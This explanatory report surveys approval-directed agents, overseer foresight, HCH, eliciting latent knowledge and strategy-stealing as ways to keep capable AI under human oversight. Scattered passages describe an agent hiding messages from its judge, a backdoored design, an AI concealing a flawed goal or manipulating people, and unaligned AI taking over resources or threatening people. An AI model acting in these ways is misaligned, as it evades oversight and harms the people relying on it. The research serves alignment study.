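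Designers who want to leave the question to the overseer must therefore make sure the overseer rates each action before observing anything new about the world. As Oesterheld notes, this makes the ratings less accurate and may slow the agent's learning. If Hugh instead rates with hindsight, one of the resources Christiano offers him, Arthur's own decision theory can again affect what Arthur does. The version with A and B avoids this problem because the operator scores a proposal before the system acts on it. Oesterheld's result covers a single decision and assumes that the overseer knows everything the agent knows.

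### Approval inside the agent

Even if Arthur's actions depend on Hugh's approval, the thinking behind them might not. Arthur might perform a calculation because it will help predict Hugh's ratings, and making good predictions would then be an internal goal. Christiano's answer on Arbital is to apply the same rule to internal decisions, so that Arthur performs the calculation because Hugh would rate that decision highly. If Hugh is consistent, a series of steps he would approve of should add up to behaviour he would approve of.

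*Abstract approval-direction* compares two ways of organising the AI's internal steps. The designers could choose every internal step to improve the rating of the final action, or they could give each kind of step its own rating function. Christiano prefers the second where possible, but he doesn't think the first is dangerous. For it to be dangerous, an internal part would have to make an irreversible mistake while the AI was choosing a single action, which he finds implausible in most cases. His best counterexample, which he doesn't take very seriously, is extortion, where an outsider threatens the AI's memory manager into forgetting a crucial fact by running many copies of it in settings that reward forgetting.

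Arthur can't check whether Hugh would approve of every low-level step. A computer moves a number from one register to another because that is the next instruction. Checking for approval also involves moving numbers between registers, so if each move needed its own check, Arthur would never get started. Goal-directed programs have the same limit, since they also run on instructions and rules of thumb that a programmer or a training process chose earlier. The designers can try to choose low-level rules that lead to behaviour Hugh would approve of, but the machine follows those rules without checking whether he would approve.

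Christiano considers the most important open question about the design to be whether anyone can build an intelligent approval-directed agent without introducing goals inside it. Goal-directed parts may be easier to train, because there is much more data about cause and effect than about what people approve of. In 2014 he also doubted that designers could get such an agent by searching through many candidate programs and keeping the ones that behaved well. A program that earned approval in every test might not seek it elsewhere, just as evolution selected humans for having descendants but most people don't try to have as many as possible. He later came to think that powerful search or gradient descent, the method that trains today's neural networks, could probably produce approval-directed agents.

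### Other act-based agents

Christiano calls approval-directed agents "act-based", a class that also includes imitation learners and narrow value learners. At the reservoir, an imitation learner does what the duty engineer would do. A narrow value learner works out what she wants in the near term, such as dry streets and a night's sleep, and acts on that. An approval-directed agent picks the option she would rate highest.

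These designs can behave differently when the AI can do things people can't. If the best way to run the reservoir is to adjust forty gates many times a second, an imitation learner has no human example to copy. The engineer might still be able to rate the adjustments if someone or something could explain them to her. *Concrete approval-directed agents* still keeps imitation as a possible substitute for approval, because an imitator doesn't search for ways to raise its score.

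The name "act-based" has become a little misleading. *List of resolved confusions about IDA* says it used to mean a simple AI that tries to act as a person would, but most people now use it for an AI that serves someone's short-term preferences on reflection. Dai also questions whether that person would be the user. In practice, the AI would have to satisfy some combination of the user, the company that developed it and perhaps the police or other government agencies. An AI built to seek approval might not let the engineer change its settings, because it would be seeking someone else's approval.

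## Must the reflector foresee as much as the AI does?

An approval-directed agent's performance is limited by its own ability or its overseer's, whichever is weaker. If Arthur, the agent, finds a brilliant plan that Hugh, the overseer, would rate poorly, Arthur drops it. An AI whose objective depends on Hugh's judgement of outcomes could carry out the same plan, because Hugh would only have to recognise that the resulting world is good.

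In chess, anyone who knows the rules can judge a finished game by checking whether a king is in checkmate. Judging a move in the middle of a game is much harder, because its value depends on replies many moves ahead. Suppose Hugh is a decent club player and Arthur could beat the world champion. If Arthur aims for a finished game that Hugh would score as a win, it plays at full strength. If it aims for moves that Hugh would approve of, it plays like Hugh with a few hours to think about each move, and the world champion would beat it.

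Alignment researchers use "competitiveness" to mean how closely a restricted AI matches the performance of an equally able AI without the restriction. One of Christiano's three biggest concerns about approval-directed agents was whether they can be competitive without an extremely powerful overseer, though he was cautiously optimistic.

### Christiano's argument

He gives his reasons in the Arbital essay that defines U and U'. He begins by saying that U' also requires the reflector to understand what each action will lead to.

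An AI can only act on consequences it can anticipate. Suppose that opening the reservoir gates on Tuesday would, through a chain of events nobody could predict, save a child from drowning in September. A perfectly wise reflector would give Tuesday's release a very high rating. The AI has no way of predicting that rating, so it doesn't affect the AI's choice. Christiano concludes that the reflector "just needs to be as wise as the AI itself", and any further wisdom would not change what the AI does.

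This argument limits how much foresight is useful, but it doesn't show that any actual reflector has that much. A person is easily wise enough for a program that sorts email. It is much harder to be as wise as an AI that plays chess better than anyone alive or designs drugs that no chemist would have thought of. It is also unclear whether "as wise" means as intelligent in general or as well informed about the particular decision.

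### When the two objectives agree

Christiano does not derive the exact condition under which the two objectives lead to the same choices. The derivation here is original to this report and uses the law of iterated expectations, a standard result in probability theory.

Let V(a) be the value of the world that action *a* leads to. Let I be everything the AI knows when it acts, and R everything the reflector knows at the end of reflection. Assume that they have the same values and the same prior (the beliefs they would hold before seeing any evidence), and that the reflector rates each action at its expected value. An outcome-judging AI then maximises

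$$\mathbb{E}[V(a) \mid I]$$

and an action-judging AI maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbb{E}[V(a) \mid R]\;\big|\;I\,\big]$$

The inner expectation is the reflector's rating, and the outer one is the AI's prediction of that rating. If R includes everything in I, the law makes the two quantities equal for every action:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbb{E}[V(a) \mid R]\;\big|\;I\,\big] = \mathbb{E}[V(a) \mid I]$$

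The AI makes the same choice under both objectives because it can't expect a better-informed person to disagree with it in a particular direction. Suppose the AI puts the chance of a storm at 40 percent. If it thought someone with all its evidence and more would say 30 percent on average, it should already have lowered its own estimate to 30.

"Everything the AI knows" has to include both what the AI has seen and what it has worked out. In chess, Hugh and Arthur look at the same board and know the same rules. Arthur knows more only because it has examined more lines of play. Hugh would have to examine those lines too, or have some other way to learn what Arthur found.

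If Hugh and Arthur have different priors, Hugh may trust the same radar picture less than Arthur does, so sharing all the data won't necessarily make them agree. Whether this is a problem depends on who is right. Christiano wanted the reflector to be able to override an AI's bad starting beliefs, so he would count some of these disagreements as corrections.

The values can differ too, even if both objectives start from the same person. After a few hours of reflection at his desk, Hugh may not care about the terns nesting below the dam, but after a thousand years he might care a great deal. If the short reflection produces the ratings for actions and the long one produces the scores for worlds, perfect foresight won't make the two objectives agree. It also won't help if Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, as he did at the bridge, because those ratings aren't expected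 values.

The AI can forecast badly even when the objectives agree. Both expectations depend on I, so if the AI has misread the weather, it makes the same mistake under either objective. A reflector who knows better helps only if the AI can tell what that reflector would say.

### A certain result and a gamble

Suppose the reservoir's spillway is leaking and the AI can repair it in two ways. Action A is an ordinary patch that yields a value of 0.6 for certain. Action B is a new sealant that yields 1 if it works and 0 if it doesn't, and the AI gives it a 0.9 chance of working.

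| Reflector | Score for A | Score the AI expects for B | AI's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores the resulting world | 0.6 | 0.9 | B |
| Scores the action, and gives B an even chance | 0.6 | 0.5 | A |
| Scores the action, and will learn whether B works | 0.6 | 0.9 | B |

In the second row the AI uses the patch, giving up 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 by its own estimate. It may know why the sealant will hold, but Hugh doesn't, and the AI maximises his rating. In the third row Hugh will rate B at 1 or 0 once he finds out whether the sealant holds. The AI expects a rating of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, so it uses the sealant. However, a reflector who finds out by watching the real repair, or an accurate simulation of it, is close to judging outcomes again.

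Hugh doesn't need to match the AI's estimate. A reflector who gave the sealant a 65 percent chance would still rate it above the patch, and the AI would lose nothing. The AI also doesn't have to be certain that Hugh will find out. Suppose he does with probability p, whether or not the sealant works, and otherwise rates it at 0.5. The expected rating for B is then 0.9p + 0.5(1 − p), which exceeds 0.6 when p is above 0.25. The reflector needs only enough foresight to rank the actions correctly, which is often much less than the AI has.

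Also, the 0.3 is a loss only if the AI is right. If the sealant has an even chance, Hugh's caution gains 0.1 on average. An action-judging objective works here as a second opinion, which is most useful when the AI is overconfident.

Christiano thinks the harm from a gap is tolerable for another reason. He writes on Arbital that if Arthur is smarter than Hugh expects, the only problem is that Arthur can't use all of its intelligence to devise excellent plans. He considers this serious, but people can notice poor performance and fix it by trial and error. An AI with a slightly wrong goal might instead use its extra intelligence to hide the mistake.

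### A smarter judge can still know too little

A reflector can be more intelligent than the AI and still lack what it needs to judge the AI's actions well. Arbital's *Informed oversight* describes a strong agent that rewards a weaker one for its work. For the weaker agent to do its best, the reward has to be an "efficient estimate" of the true value relative to that agent, meaning that the agent can't predict the reward's errors. The strong agent's greater intelligence doesn't guarantee this, because the weaker agent may have thought of something the strong one didn't.

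Suppose the weaker agent solves a Sudoku puzzle but hands in only part of its solution. The judge has to decide whether those numbers belong to any complete solution. The judge can easily solve the puzzle itself, but if the puzzle has many solutions, the one it finds will probably differ from the agent's, so it can't tell whether the partial answer is correct.

Here the weaker agent could show the rest of its solution. The problem is harder when the judge wants pictures of cats with no hidden messages and can't detect a well-hidden one. The judge then has to give every picture the same score. Somebody who knows how to extract a message can prove that it is there, but there is no short proof that a picture contains none. A commenter on the page expected realistic decisions to involve many arguments on both sides, and asked how to get the agent to reveal the ones against its own proposal.

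Letting the judge see the agent's thoughts would solve both problems if the judge could understand those thoughts. In 80,000 Hours' interview *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, Christiano imagines an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with an inscrutable argument about physics. People can build it and see whether the consequences are good, which means judging the outcome, or they can refuse because they don't understand it, which means "permanently foreclosing some large space of possible things your AI could do".

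Both the person and the AI can also lack relevant information. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) studies a person and an AI who want the same result but have different information. The AI can act, switch itself off or let the person decide. The paper proves that if either one knows everything relevant that the other knows, that one can make every decision alone without any loss.

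The situation changes when each has private knowledge. In one of their examples, the AI writes code to delete some files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI knows whether its code is the legacy or modern kind. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
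|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always asks, the person approves only on version 2.0, and the average payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75 if the AI runs legacy code immediately and asks only about modern code.

The same game shows that an approval-directed agent may fall short of the minimum of the two abilities, which is only an upper limit. Suppose that running the code also lowers the payoff by 0.6, and that Arthur predicts Hugh's rating instead of asking him. Hugh knows only the version. He would rate running the code at −1.6 on version 1.0 and 1.4 on version 2.0. Arthur doesn't know the version, so it expects a rating of −0.1 whichever kind of code it has written. It therefore never runs the code, and the average payoff is 0. If either had decided alone, Arthur would have run only the legacy code and averaged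 0.2, while Hugh would have run code only on version 2.0 and averaged 0.7.

If the hypothetical Hugh could also see the code, he would know everything Arthur knows, and Arthur would go back to averaging 0.2. If Arthur showed the real Hugh the code and asked, they would run it only in the two good cases and average 1.7. Predicting Hugh's rating can't give Arthur facts that only the real Hugh has.

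### Predicting the future and valuing it

Christiano makes two claims that seem to conflict about which objective needs the wiser reflector. He says that judging actions also requires foresight, but on Arbital he says that the bar for entrusting someone with the entire future "seems much higher" than the bar for working out what today's actions will do.

How much judging outcomes helps depends on whether the hard part is predicting what will happen or deciding how good it is. In chess, the result of a move is hard to predict but a finished game is trivial to score, so judging outcomes is far easier than judging moves. Suppose instead that a pill permanently removes grief and has no other effect. The result of handing it out is easy to predict, but someone would still have to decide whether a world without grief is better, and that is no easier than judging the act of handing out the pill.

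The extra requirement Christiano claims is foresight. Only a reflector who judges actions needs it, and they may need as much as the AI has. The higher bar he claims is mainly about valuing, since someone who rates tonight's release of water can think about floods and crops and ignore the unfamiliar minds of the distant future.

That advantage shrinks when the action is something like releasing a new technology. The reflector can leave some of the value judgments to later people by favouring actions that keep options open, but they still have to predict which actions do that.

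### Can Hugh's copies keep up?

Among the ways to make Hugh a stronger judge, HCH has the most developed theory. Christiano proposed it in 2016, and the name stands for "Humans Consulting HCH". Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as he would answer it if he had the same machine. So he can consult a copy of himself, who can consult further copies, and so on. To rate a release of water, he might ask one copy how wet the soil is upstream and another how reliable the forecast has been. Each copy could divide its question further, until every copy had a question that a person could answer in an afternoon.

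This is much less outlandish than living for a million years inside an infinite computer. But it requires that large teams of people can follow any kind of reasoning that works, if they divide it into small enough steps. Christiano tries to state that condition precisely in *Towards formalizing universality* (2019).

The definition compares a question-answering system, such as HCH, with another computation, such as an AI. You can find out what the system believes by asking it. The other computation may not answer questions, so Christiano allows any reasonable way of inferring its beliefs from its behaviour. If a chess program sacrifices a knight, you might assume that it is trying to win and infer that it believes the attack will succeed. The system must be better informed than the computation under every such interpretation.

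"Better informed" can't mean more accurate about everything, because learning a true fact sometimes moves your other beliefs in the wrong direction. Christiano's definition uses the viewpoint of a third party, whose expectations he writes as 𝔼. Beliefs 𝔼¹ dominate beliefs 𝔼² if, for every bounded quantity X and every suitable fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs,

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \Phi(\mathbb{E}^1, \mathbb{E}^2)] = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbb{E}^1[X] \;\big|\; \Phi(\mathbb{E}^1, \mathbb{E}^2)\,\big]$$

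In other words, the third party still trusts 𝔼¹ after hearing 𝔼²'s estimate. If HCH puts the chance of a storm at 30 percent and the AI puts it at 40, someone who hears both figures should still say 30. Christiano calls a system "ascription universal" if it dominates every computation in this way, given only slightly more resources than that computation. This is close to the condition in the derivation above, that the reflector already knows everything useful that the AI knows.

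A universal overseer would also be hard to trick. If an AI designed a computer with a hidden backdoor that worked, the overseer would know about it. But whether a system counts as universal depends on who is judging. If Alice lacks a fact that you know, a system with Alice as its judge won't be universal from your point of view.

HCH seems able to follow some kinds of AI reasoning. If an AI predicts people's behaviour from a rule such as "Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying", HCH can check the rule against past data and make the same deductions. But if the AI predicts behaviour by simulating every atom in a room that contains Alice and Bob, HCH has to work out which atoms make up Alice and what their movements imply about her to learn what the AI knows about her.

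Christiano's hardest case is a program that forecasts the stock market by filling in a huge table of numbers. One number is the forecast, and the rest contain accurate but unlabelled beliefs about the world. HCH can learn from the program's record that its forecasts are good, but it also has to find out what the other numbers represent and whether to trust them. Christiano hoped that searching for the labels would not be much harder than finding the program, but he worried much more about opaque methods that work than about AIs that design other AIs. He also thought none of the practical versions he listed would be universal without further ideas.

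The mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan may be a human example of the problem. In *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* (2019), Alex Zhu retells how Ramanujan solved a puzzle about a street with houses numbered from 1 to n. The house numbers to the left of one house add up to the same total as those to its right. The puzzle is to find n, which is between 50 and 500, and the number of that house. The answers are 288 and 204. Ramanujan gave a continued fraction that solved every puzzle of the same kind. He explained that he knew at once that the answer was a continued fraction, asked himself which one, and then saw it.

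Other mathematicians have since proved nearly all of Ramanujan's results, so explicit reasoning is good at checking them. But Zhu knew of nobody later who had reasoned in Ramanujan's style, and doubted that breaking thoughts into explicit steps could reproduce it. Checking is often enough for a reflector. If the AI proposes publishing a theorem and supplies the proof, Hugh's copies can verify it line by line. Their job is harder when the AI proposes spending ten years on a conjecture because it looks promising, since they then have only the intuition to judge. They could still rely on its track record, as Christiano's definition permits, but only where past cases resemble the new one.

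Wei Dai replied that HCH would probably have to reverse-engineer a theorem prover that worked like Ramanujan, find out why it worked and then reason in the same way. He thought this was plausible, but did not see why it should be quick. Understanding the program might require entirely new theory, and the computing power needed could grow faster than linearly with the power needed to run it. If it grew as the square, an AI with ten times the computing power would need an overseer with a hundred times as much. A commenter suggested rejecting any computation that HCH can't understand within a fixed computing budget. That would be safer, but it would again exclude the particle accelerator.

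The time and effort this takes matter less for a hypothetical reflector, because no real person has to spend them. The AI doesn't have to reproduce the whole reflection, either. In the spillway example, it predicted a rating of 0.9 for the sealant without knowing how Hugh would find out whether it worked. An AI that is confident in a theory can similarly infer that people who studied it for long enough would probably come to accept it. But the resulting rating is largely the AI's own opinion, so it adds little as a second opinion. If real people have to supply the ratings, or train a model to supply them, somebody has to spend the time and effort needed to understand what is being rated.

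### When the AI's ideas are new

Byrnes argues that strengthening the overseer won't work for an AI that invents things. If an AI simply tries to earn its overseer's approval, the overseer is outside the AI and can see the results of its plans. In an approval-directed agent, a learned imitation of the overseer is part of the AI's thought process and judges each plan before the AI acts on it. Suppose an AI designing futuristic nanotechnology has an idea about a kind of plasma that nobody has studied. The imitated overseer doesn't know what the words mean, so it can't tell whether the idea is worth exploring.

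An actual supervisor could go away and study plasma physics, but in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026), Byrnes argues that an imitation of that supervisor probably couldn't. A person's brain changes over weeks or months as they learn a new field. An imitator whose weights (the numbers in a neural network that training adjusts) are fixed after training has to reproduce the effects of that learning without any such change.

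Byrnes proposes a thought experiment in which someone trains a language model on text with all traces of linear algebra removed, then gives it several linear algebra textbooks and a difficult question that the textbooks don't answer directly. He predicts that the model will fail. Each time it produces another piece of text, it processes everything it has read through a fixed number of layers. It can't understand eigenvectors until it understands matrices, and there may not be enough layers to work through all the ideas in order. The model can write itself notes, but Byrnes thinks it would find them just as unintelligible as the textbooks.

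Nobody had run the experiment when Byrnes wrote this, and several commenters disagreed with him. One argued that a model could write explanations suited to its own way of reading, and that training by trial and error could teach it which explanations helped. The same commenter thought that automating AI research might require very few new concepts, because the existing fields are so well developed. Another pointed to a method from the company Sakana AI, published in February 2026, that quickly turns a document into changes to a model's weights. Byrnes did not count this as real continual learning. He allowed that a system that kept retraining its weights might learn, but said this learning wouldn't come from imitation.

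The argument is strongest against a fixed copy of today's Hugh. Designers could retrain the copy whenever the real Hugh learned something, but it would still fall behind whenever the AI learned faster than he did. Alternatively, the AI could use its own knowledge of physics to predict what a better-educated Hugh would say, but that would make the prediction a less independent check on the AI.

Dai wondered whether people have the same problem. The most brilliant people often go into mathematics, where others can check their work, and less often into philosophy or long-term strategy, where others can't. Dai argued that if this is because approval is hard to earn for work that nobody can judge, then people aren't evidence that the problem is solvable.

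Byrnes answered that he had something narrower in mind. A string theorist might take pride in behaving in ways that Jesus, or a favourite cartoon character, would approve of. Neither could assess an idea in string theory, but imagining their approval could still make the physicist more honest. Dai replied that if the imagined approval differed from what was good, nothing would correct it. Byrnes's version also gives up part of the original design, because the imagined supervisor rules out dishonest plans but some other motive has to choose among the rest.

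### Trusting an abler agent

A person could also ask when it makes sense to rely on the AI's foresight instead of trying to match it. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, model a person who can either make a decision or hand it to an agent. Whether the person should hand it over depends on how accurate the agent's beliefs are, how closely its values match the person's, and which options it has (its reach).

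In one of their examples, Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, or leave it shut and get nothing. She gains 2 on average by opening it. Bob can rule out one of the wrong values before he chooses. If he wanted only what Alice wants, his choices would give her 2.33 on average. But opening the box also brings him a private bonus of 4 or a private penalty of 3, with equal probability. If he stands to get the bonus, he always opens it. If he faces the penalty, he opens it only after ruling out −5. Alice's average falls to 1.92, less than the 2 she gets by always opening it, so she should decide for herself.

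If opening the box had lowered Bob's payoff by 1 instead of 3, he would also have opened it after ruling out the 3. Alice's average would then have been 2.17, and he would have been worth trusting. The conditions are much stricter for someone who wants to hand over every possible decision. Even if the agent shares her values, she needs what Dorst and colleagues call total trust: whenever she learns that the agent expects some quantity to be at least *t*, she must expect it to be at least *t* too. Herrmann and colleagues prove that if the values may differ, she must also agree with the agent's preferences between actions once she learns what it believes and wants.

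An outcome-judging design leaves all the forecasting to the AI, for every decision the AI will ever make. Even if the designers have specified the reflector's values perfectly, they must trust the AI's forecasts completely to be sure they would never prefer their own choice. An action-judging design lets the reflector disagree with the AI, but loses the 0.3 in the spillway example whenever the reflector disagrees and the AI was right.

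Trust can be much more selective for a limited kind of decision. Suppose Alice thinks rain is as likely as not, and that Bob will say either 60 percent or 40 percent. She also thinks he is far too timid, because it will certainly rain if he says 60 and certainly won't if he says 40. If the only decision is whether to buy a ticket that pays 1 if it rains, she can't do worse on average by letting Bob choose, whatever the price. But if he says 60 and the ticket costs 0.9, he will refuse it, while she would want to buy it after hearing his forecast. She can reasonably let him handle the tickets without adopting his forecasts for anything else.

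Reach can matter even when both parties have the same beliefs and values. In another example, Alice can choose only among gambles that are mostly poor, while Bob also has access to two that can't lose. Alice's decisions are worth 0.67 on average and Bob's are worth 1.9, although they reason the same way. She could pay him a modest fee to choose for her and still gain. An AI that is allowed to use accelerator designs no physicist understands has the same kind of advantage over one that needs approval for each step. But reach can also make matters worse, because an AI that can conduct high-stakes negotiations by itself may get into situations that no person would have faced.

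## Can a limited reflector hand the judgement to its future selves?

A person who can't follow an AI's plans can usually still judge simple things, such as whether someone has had dinner. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) try to build an objective for a very capable AI from such simple judgements. The present person considers only what would happen to possible versions of themselves over the next day or so, and chooses one of them to make the next judgement. That version chooses another, and so on, until a version far along the chain is wise enough to say what the AI should do now. Christiano and colleagues offer this as a rough illustration, and don't claim it is precise or even necessarily desirable.

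### The locked door and the missed meal

Suppose an AI looks after Ruth's house and is considering whether to lock the front door tonight. It predicts what would happen in each case, and each prediction includes tomorrow's Ruth. When Ruth asks about these future selves, the AI says the one behind the locked door will have eaten and the other will have missed a meal. Ruth doesn't know how locking the door will affect the rest of her life, and she doesn't try to work it out. She prefers the day when she eats, so she delegates to the Ruth who would live through it, whom Christiano and colleagues call H₁.

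Ruth's full choice is wider, because the AI is considering many possible worlds and she picks her favourite person from all of them. By default she picks a version of herself from the near future, since she trusts people who are very like her. But she could pick someone else if she were about to die, or if she thought a friend would make wiser decisions.

H₁ then picks H₂ from the same collection of worlds, H₂ picks H₃, and so on:

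$$H_{t+1} = \arg\max_{h}\ \text{trust}_{H_t}(h)$$

Here *h* can be anyone who appears in the worlds the AI is considering, and the formula picks the person the current delegate would most trust to decide. H₁ lives tomorrow, so nobody can ask her anything tonight, and the AI has to predict her choice. After a great many steps, the AI takes the action it predicts the last delegate would like best.

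The AI can't promise Ruth a particular tomorrow, because outcomes depend partly on chance. Locking the door might give her a 95 percent chance of a quiet night and a 5 percent chance of being stuck outside without a key. So she chooses between probability distributions over delegates, and each later distribution has to suit a delegate drawn at random from the one before. It isn't obvious how to combine the wishes of a well-fed Ruth and a locked-out one, although Christiano and colleagues think this problem is solvable. Ruth may even prefer a distribution to a single delegate, in case the one who looks best to her is unusually likely to choose badly.

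### Who has to foresee what

The chain matters more when the decision is about something Ruth can't evaluate. Suppose the AI could buy the farmland below the reservoir. In sixty years the valley might be a town, a wetland or something nobody has thought of yet, and Ruth has no idea which would be best.

| | What they predict | What they judge |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth today | Who is likely to judge well | Which possible tomorrow she prefers |
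| The AI | What each action leads to, and what each delegate would say | Nothing |
| The last delegate | Nothing about today's action, since the AI describes its results | How good those results are |

Ruth says only that she wants to be fed, unhurt and able to think about the valley later. The AI works out that owning the land would keep more options open, and that someone sixty years from now would probably be unhappy if a rival had bought it. The later delegates decide what the land is for.

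So each link in the chain works like a small outcome-judging objective, except that the person scores a day in the life of somebody familiar instead of a million years of history. This lets Ruth have preferences about things she doesn't understand yet, because she adopts whatever preferences her successors will have once they understand them.

The AI only needs to know that people in the distant future will want to be alive and to have the means to act on their conclusions. Christiano and colleagues don't expect any AI to know what those people will think. In the farmland case, the AI can buy the land without guessing whether they will build a town on it. Such a vague prediction would be much less useful if the AI had to choose today between permanently draining the valley and permanently flooding it.

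### What changed from the 2012 proposal

Christiano's 2012 proposal also used a person's later conclusions to define the score, but the person reached them inside a hypothetical computer with unlimited computing power. When Wei Dai asked what was wrong with that version, Christiano's main worry was one Dai had raised at the time, that an AI might gain power in the real world without being able to reason about such an abstract definition. He worried less about how such strange surroundings would affect the person's conclusions.

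The new version requires only answers that the AI should be able to give anyway. Some are easy predictions about people, and others are predictions about the future that any AI would need to gain power. The delegates live in the real world with an AI to defend them. They can hand over to a simulated person, but they don't have to start there. Ideally, Christiano would like every delegate to be indistinguishable from the people who will really exist, so that none of them would conclude from their surroundings that they are one of the hypothetical people whose job is to work out the utility function.

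Dai also worried that the chain might lead to someone in a future that the AI considers very unlikely. An AI can seek power by predicting only the likely futures, so it may be bad at predicting this person. Christiano replied that he meant delegates who closely resemble the people who will actually exist, and that very alien ones scared him too.

Dai also wondered how the AI could get the last delegate's opinion about tonight's decision, since that person would be busy with their own life. The AI could put a copy of them in a virtual room and explain the situation, but then, as in 2012, the copy would know that it wasn't in the real world. Christiano would rather ask each delegate only what they want their own future to be like. If a delegate wants food for the night and the AI has no way to get any, the AI backs up and considers a different earlier choice. The delegate never has to judge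 the whole situation, or even know that the AI is about to back up.

Christiano didn't think this would work completely. A delegate might become wise enough to see that something in her own past was a mistake. If she reports it, the AI will choose a different past and she will never exist, so she has a reason to keep quiet. And if delegates always prefer the future they are in, the AI no longer has an incentive to get into a good position. He said it wasn't clear how to handle this.

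Backing up also depends on answering difficult questions. The AI might have to say what Ruth would answer next week if it took one action now and another in a few days. Christiano and colleagues aren't sure this is reasonable to ask. They think it is plausible only because any agent that plans far ahead must consider such possibilities at least implicitly.

### What has to be true for this to go well

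Keeping people safe and reasonably happy has to be fairly easy, even while the AI carries out complicated plans to gain influence and keep options open. People also have to accept a future in which AI systems mostly wait for people to work out what is good, and provide only the basics by today's moral standards until then. Both the AI and the people have to be able to reason about their situation at least as well as Christiano and colleagues do in their report.

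If today's standards are wrong, an AI that waits may let a terrible practice continue until people recognise that it is terrible. Whether this is acceptable depends on how long the reflection takes and how bad the practice is.

A long chain also gives small mistakes many chances to accumulate. Suppose each day's delegation has a 1 in 10,000 chance of going wrong in a way that nobody later corrects. Over thirty years, or about 10,950 days, the chance that it never happens is

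$$(1 - 0.0001)^{10{,}950} \approx 0.33$$

With a daily risk of one in a million, the chance is about 0.99. So the scheme needs delegates who are either extremely reliable or able to notice their predecessors' mistakes.

Christiano and colleagues accept the danger because people already live with it. Everyone makes choices each day that affect who they will be tomorrow, and hopes that this "bucket brigade" will eventually lead to good conclusions. Christiano and colleagues say it is not at all clear that indefinite delegation leads somewhere good, but they think the question is basically the same without AI. They add that people could be as cautious about changing themselves as they are now, and that if our future selves still can't work out what to do, with many generations to think and whatever tools they can build, there isn't much hope for any other approach.

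The comparison with ordinary life is reassuring only if people's conditions stay fairly normal. Christiano and colleagues imagine a slightly different atmosphere that slowly drives people mad without making any single day look wrong. By the time the effects are serious, the situation is too unfamiliar for today's people to recognise the problem. An AI could reduce this risk without knowing why the new air is harmful, by keeping people in conditions like those they are adapted to and changing things slowly where it is unsure. But keeping people safe this way is harder than giving Ruth her dinner, because the AI also has to notice which changes to her surroundings might affect her judgement.

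### Keeping up with an AI that doesn't wait

While people are reflecting, a rival AI that doesn't care about them could take over everything they might have wanted to use. Christiano hopes that such an AI would have no advantage over one that does care. He calls this the strategy-stealing assumption: for any plan an unaligned AI could use to shape the long-run future, people with similar resources could follow a corresponding plan and gain about as much flexible influence. Influence is flexible if it can serve many purposes, as money, land and computing power can.

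In a July 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith illustrates the idea with a utilitarian competing against an AI that wants to make paperclips. The utilitarian can gather resources exactly as the AI does and behave differently only at the end, when using them.

Christiano and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the chain of delegates. An unaligned AI with long-term plans has to gather resources for future copies of itself, which will gather more for the copies after them. Ruth's AI likewise has to gather resources for tomorrow's Ruth, who will use them to help the Ruth of the day after. An AI that can plan for its own successors should therefore be able to plan for hers. Ruth's AI also has to learn what she means by being safe and how she would like to change, but Christiano and colleagues hope this is a small addition.

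They expect good results if the AI is as smart as its unaligned rivals, can reason about people at a basic level and honestly answers questions about predicted futures. If no AI can gain lasting influence, Ruth's AI doesn't need to gain any and can concentrate on the near future.

Christiano has listed many ways strategy stealing could fail. For example, an unaligned AI could threaten to kill people, and those people's own AI might not be able to make an equally effective threat because the unaligned AI is less fragile than they are. Dai worried that an AI that respects its user's short-term wishes will also respect the user's mistakes, which would put it at a disadvantage against an AI without such a user. Christiano replied that he meant something more like a wish to gain influence that the user can draw on later, with the AI's advice about which resources are worth having. He didn't mean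 wishes like starting a car company because car companies are profitable.

This answers the objection about car companies, but a person may also make mistakes about how much risk to take or how long to reflect. Carlsmith argues that good values could lose for this kind of reason even if every AI did exactly what its owner wanted. His example is a "locust", an agent that wants only to consume resources as fast as possible. When it reaches a new galaxy, it might burn the whole galaxy to get to the next one 1 percent faster. People who want to use the galaxy for something wouldn't do that, nor would the paperclip maker. People could at least negotiate with the paperclip maker to avoid a wasteful race, but the locust has no reason to agree because it wants to burn things.

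Nobody knows whether wasting resources would help anyone win such a race. One commenter on Carlsmith's talk thought there was roughly an 80 percent chance that defenders would have the advantage in space, in which case locusts couldn't take much from people who had already settled. The same commenter worried that a race to launch the first probes could disadvantage anyone who wanted to think before launching. Ruth's scheme is especially vulnerable to such a race because it depends on having time to think.

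### Does the judging have to get better as the AI does?

Jonathan Uesato disputed how much delegation would help in a post of 6 January 2022, one of the responses that LessWrong's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* lists. The post discusses "foresight evaluations", meaning judgements that people make before an action's consequences can influence them. The AI can still make the predictions, but people need to be able to understand them well enough to judge them.

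Uesato thought this would be hard in realistic cases. A future with powerful AI might contain new technologies, ideologies and social norms, and its inhabitants might want things that make no sense to us. Checking whether they seem happy isn't enough, because an AI might have manipulated them into being happy, as a carefully designed advertisement might make someone delighted with a world full of paperclips. So somebody outside that future has to judge it.

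A delegate from the near future has an advantage over us, but Uesato argued that the delegate faces essentially the same problem. She still has to evaluate futures that may be very different from her own. To keep up with a powerful AI, she would therefore need much the same help as someone evaluating those futures directly today. That help might come from a debate between two AIs, or from dividing a hard question into parts that people can answer.

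Christiano agreed that the futures would be far too complicated for people in 2022 to judge, and said that ARC used the name "flourishing-prime" for bad outcomes that are very hard to tell apart from flourishing. He also agreed that simply asking future people how good things are would bring the problem back. The main difference he saw was that the delegates would be smarter, and would hopefully have learned everything that an AI from 2022 knew.

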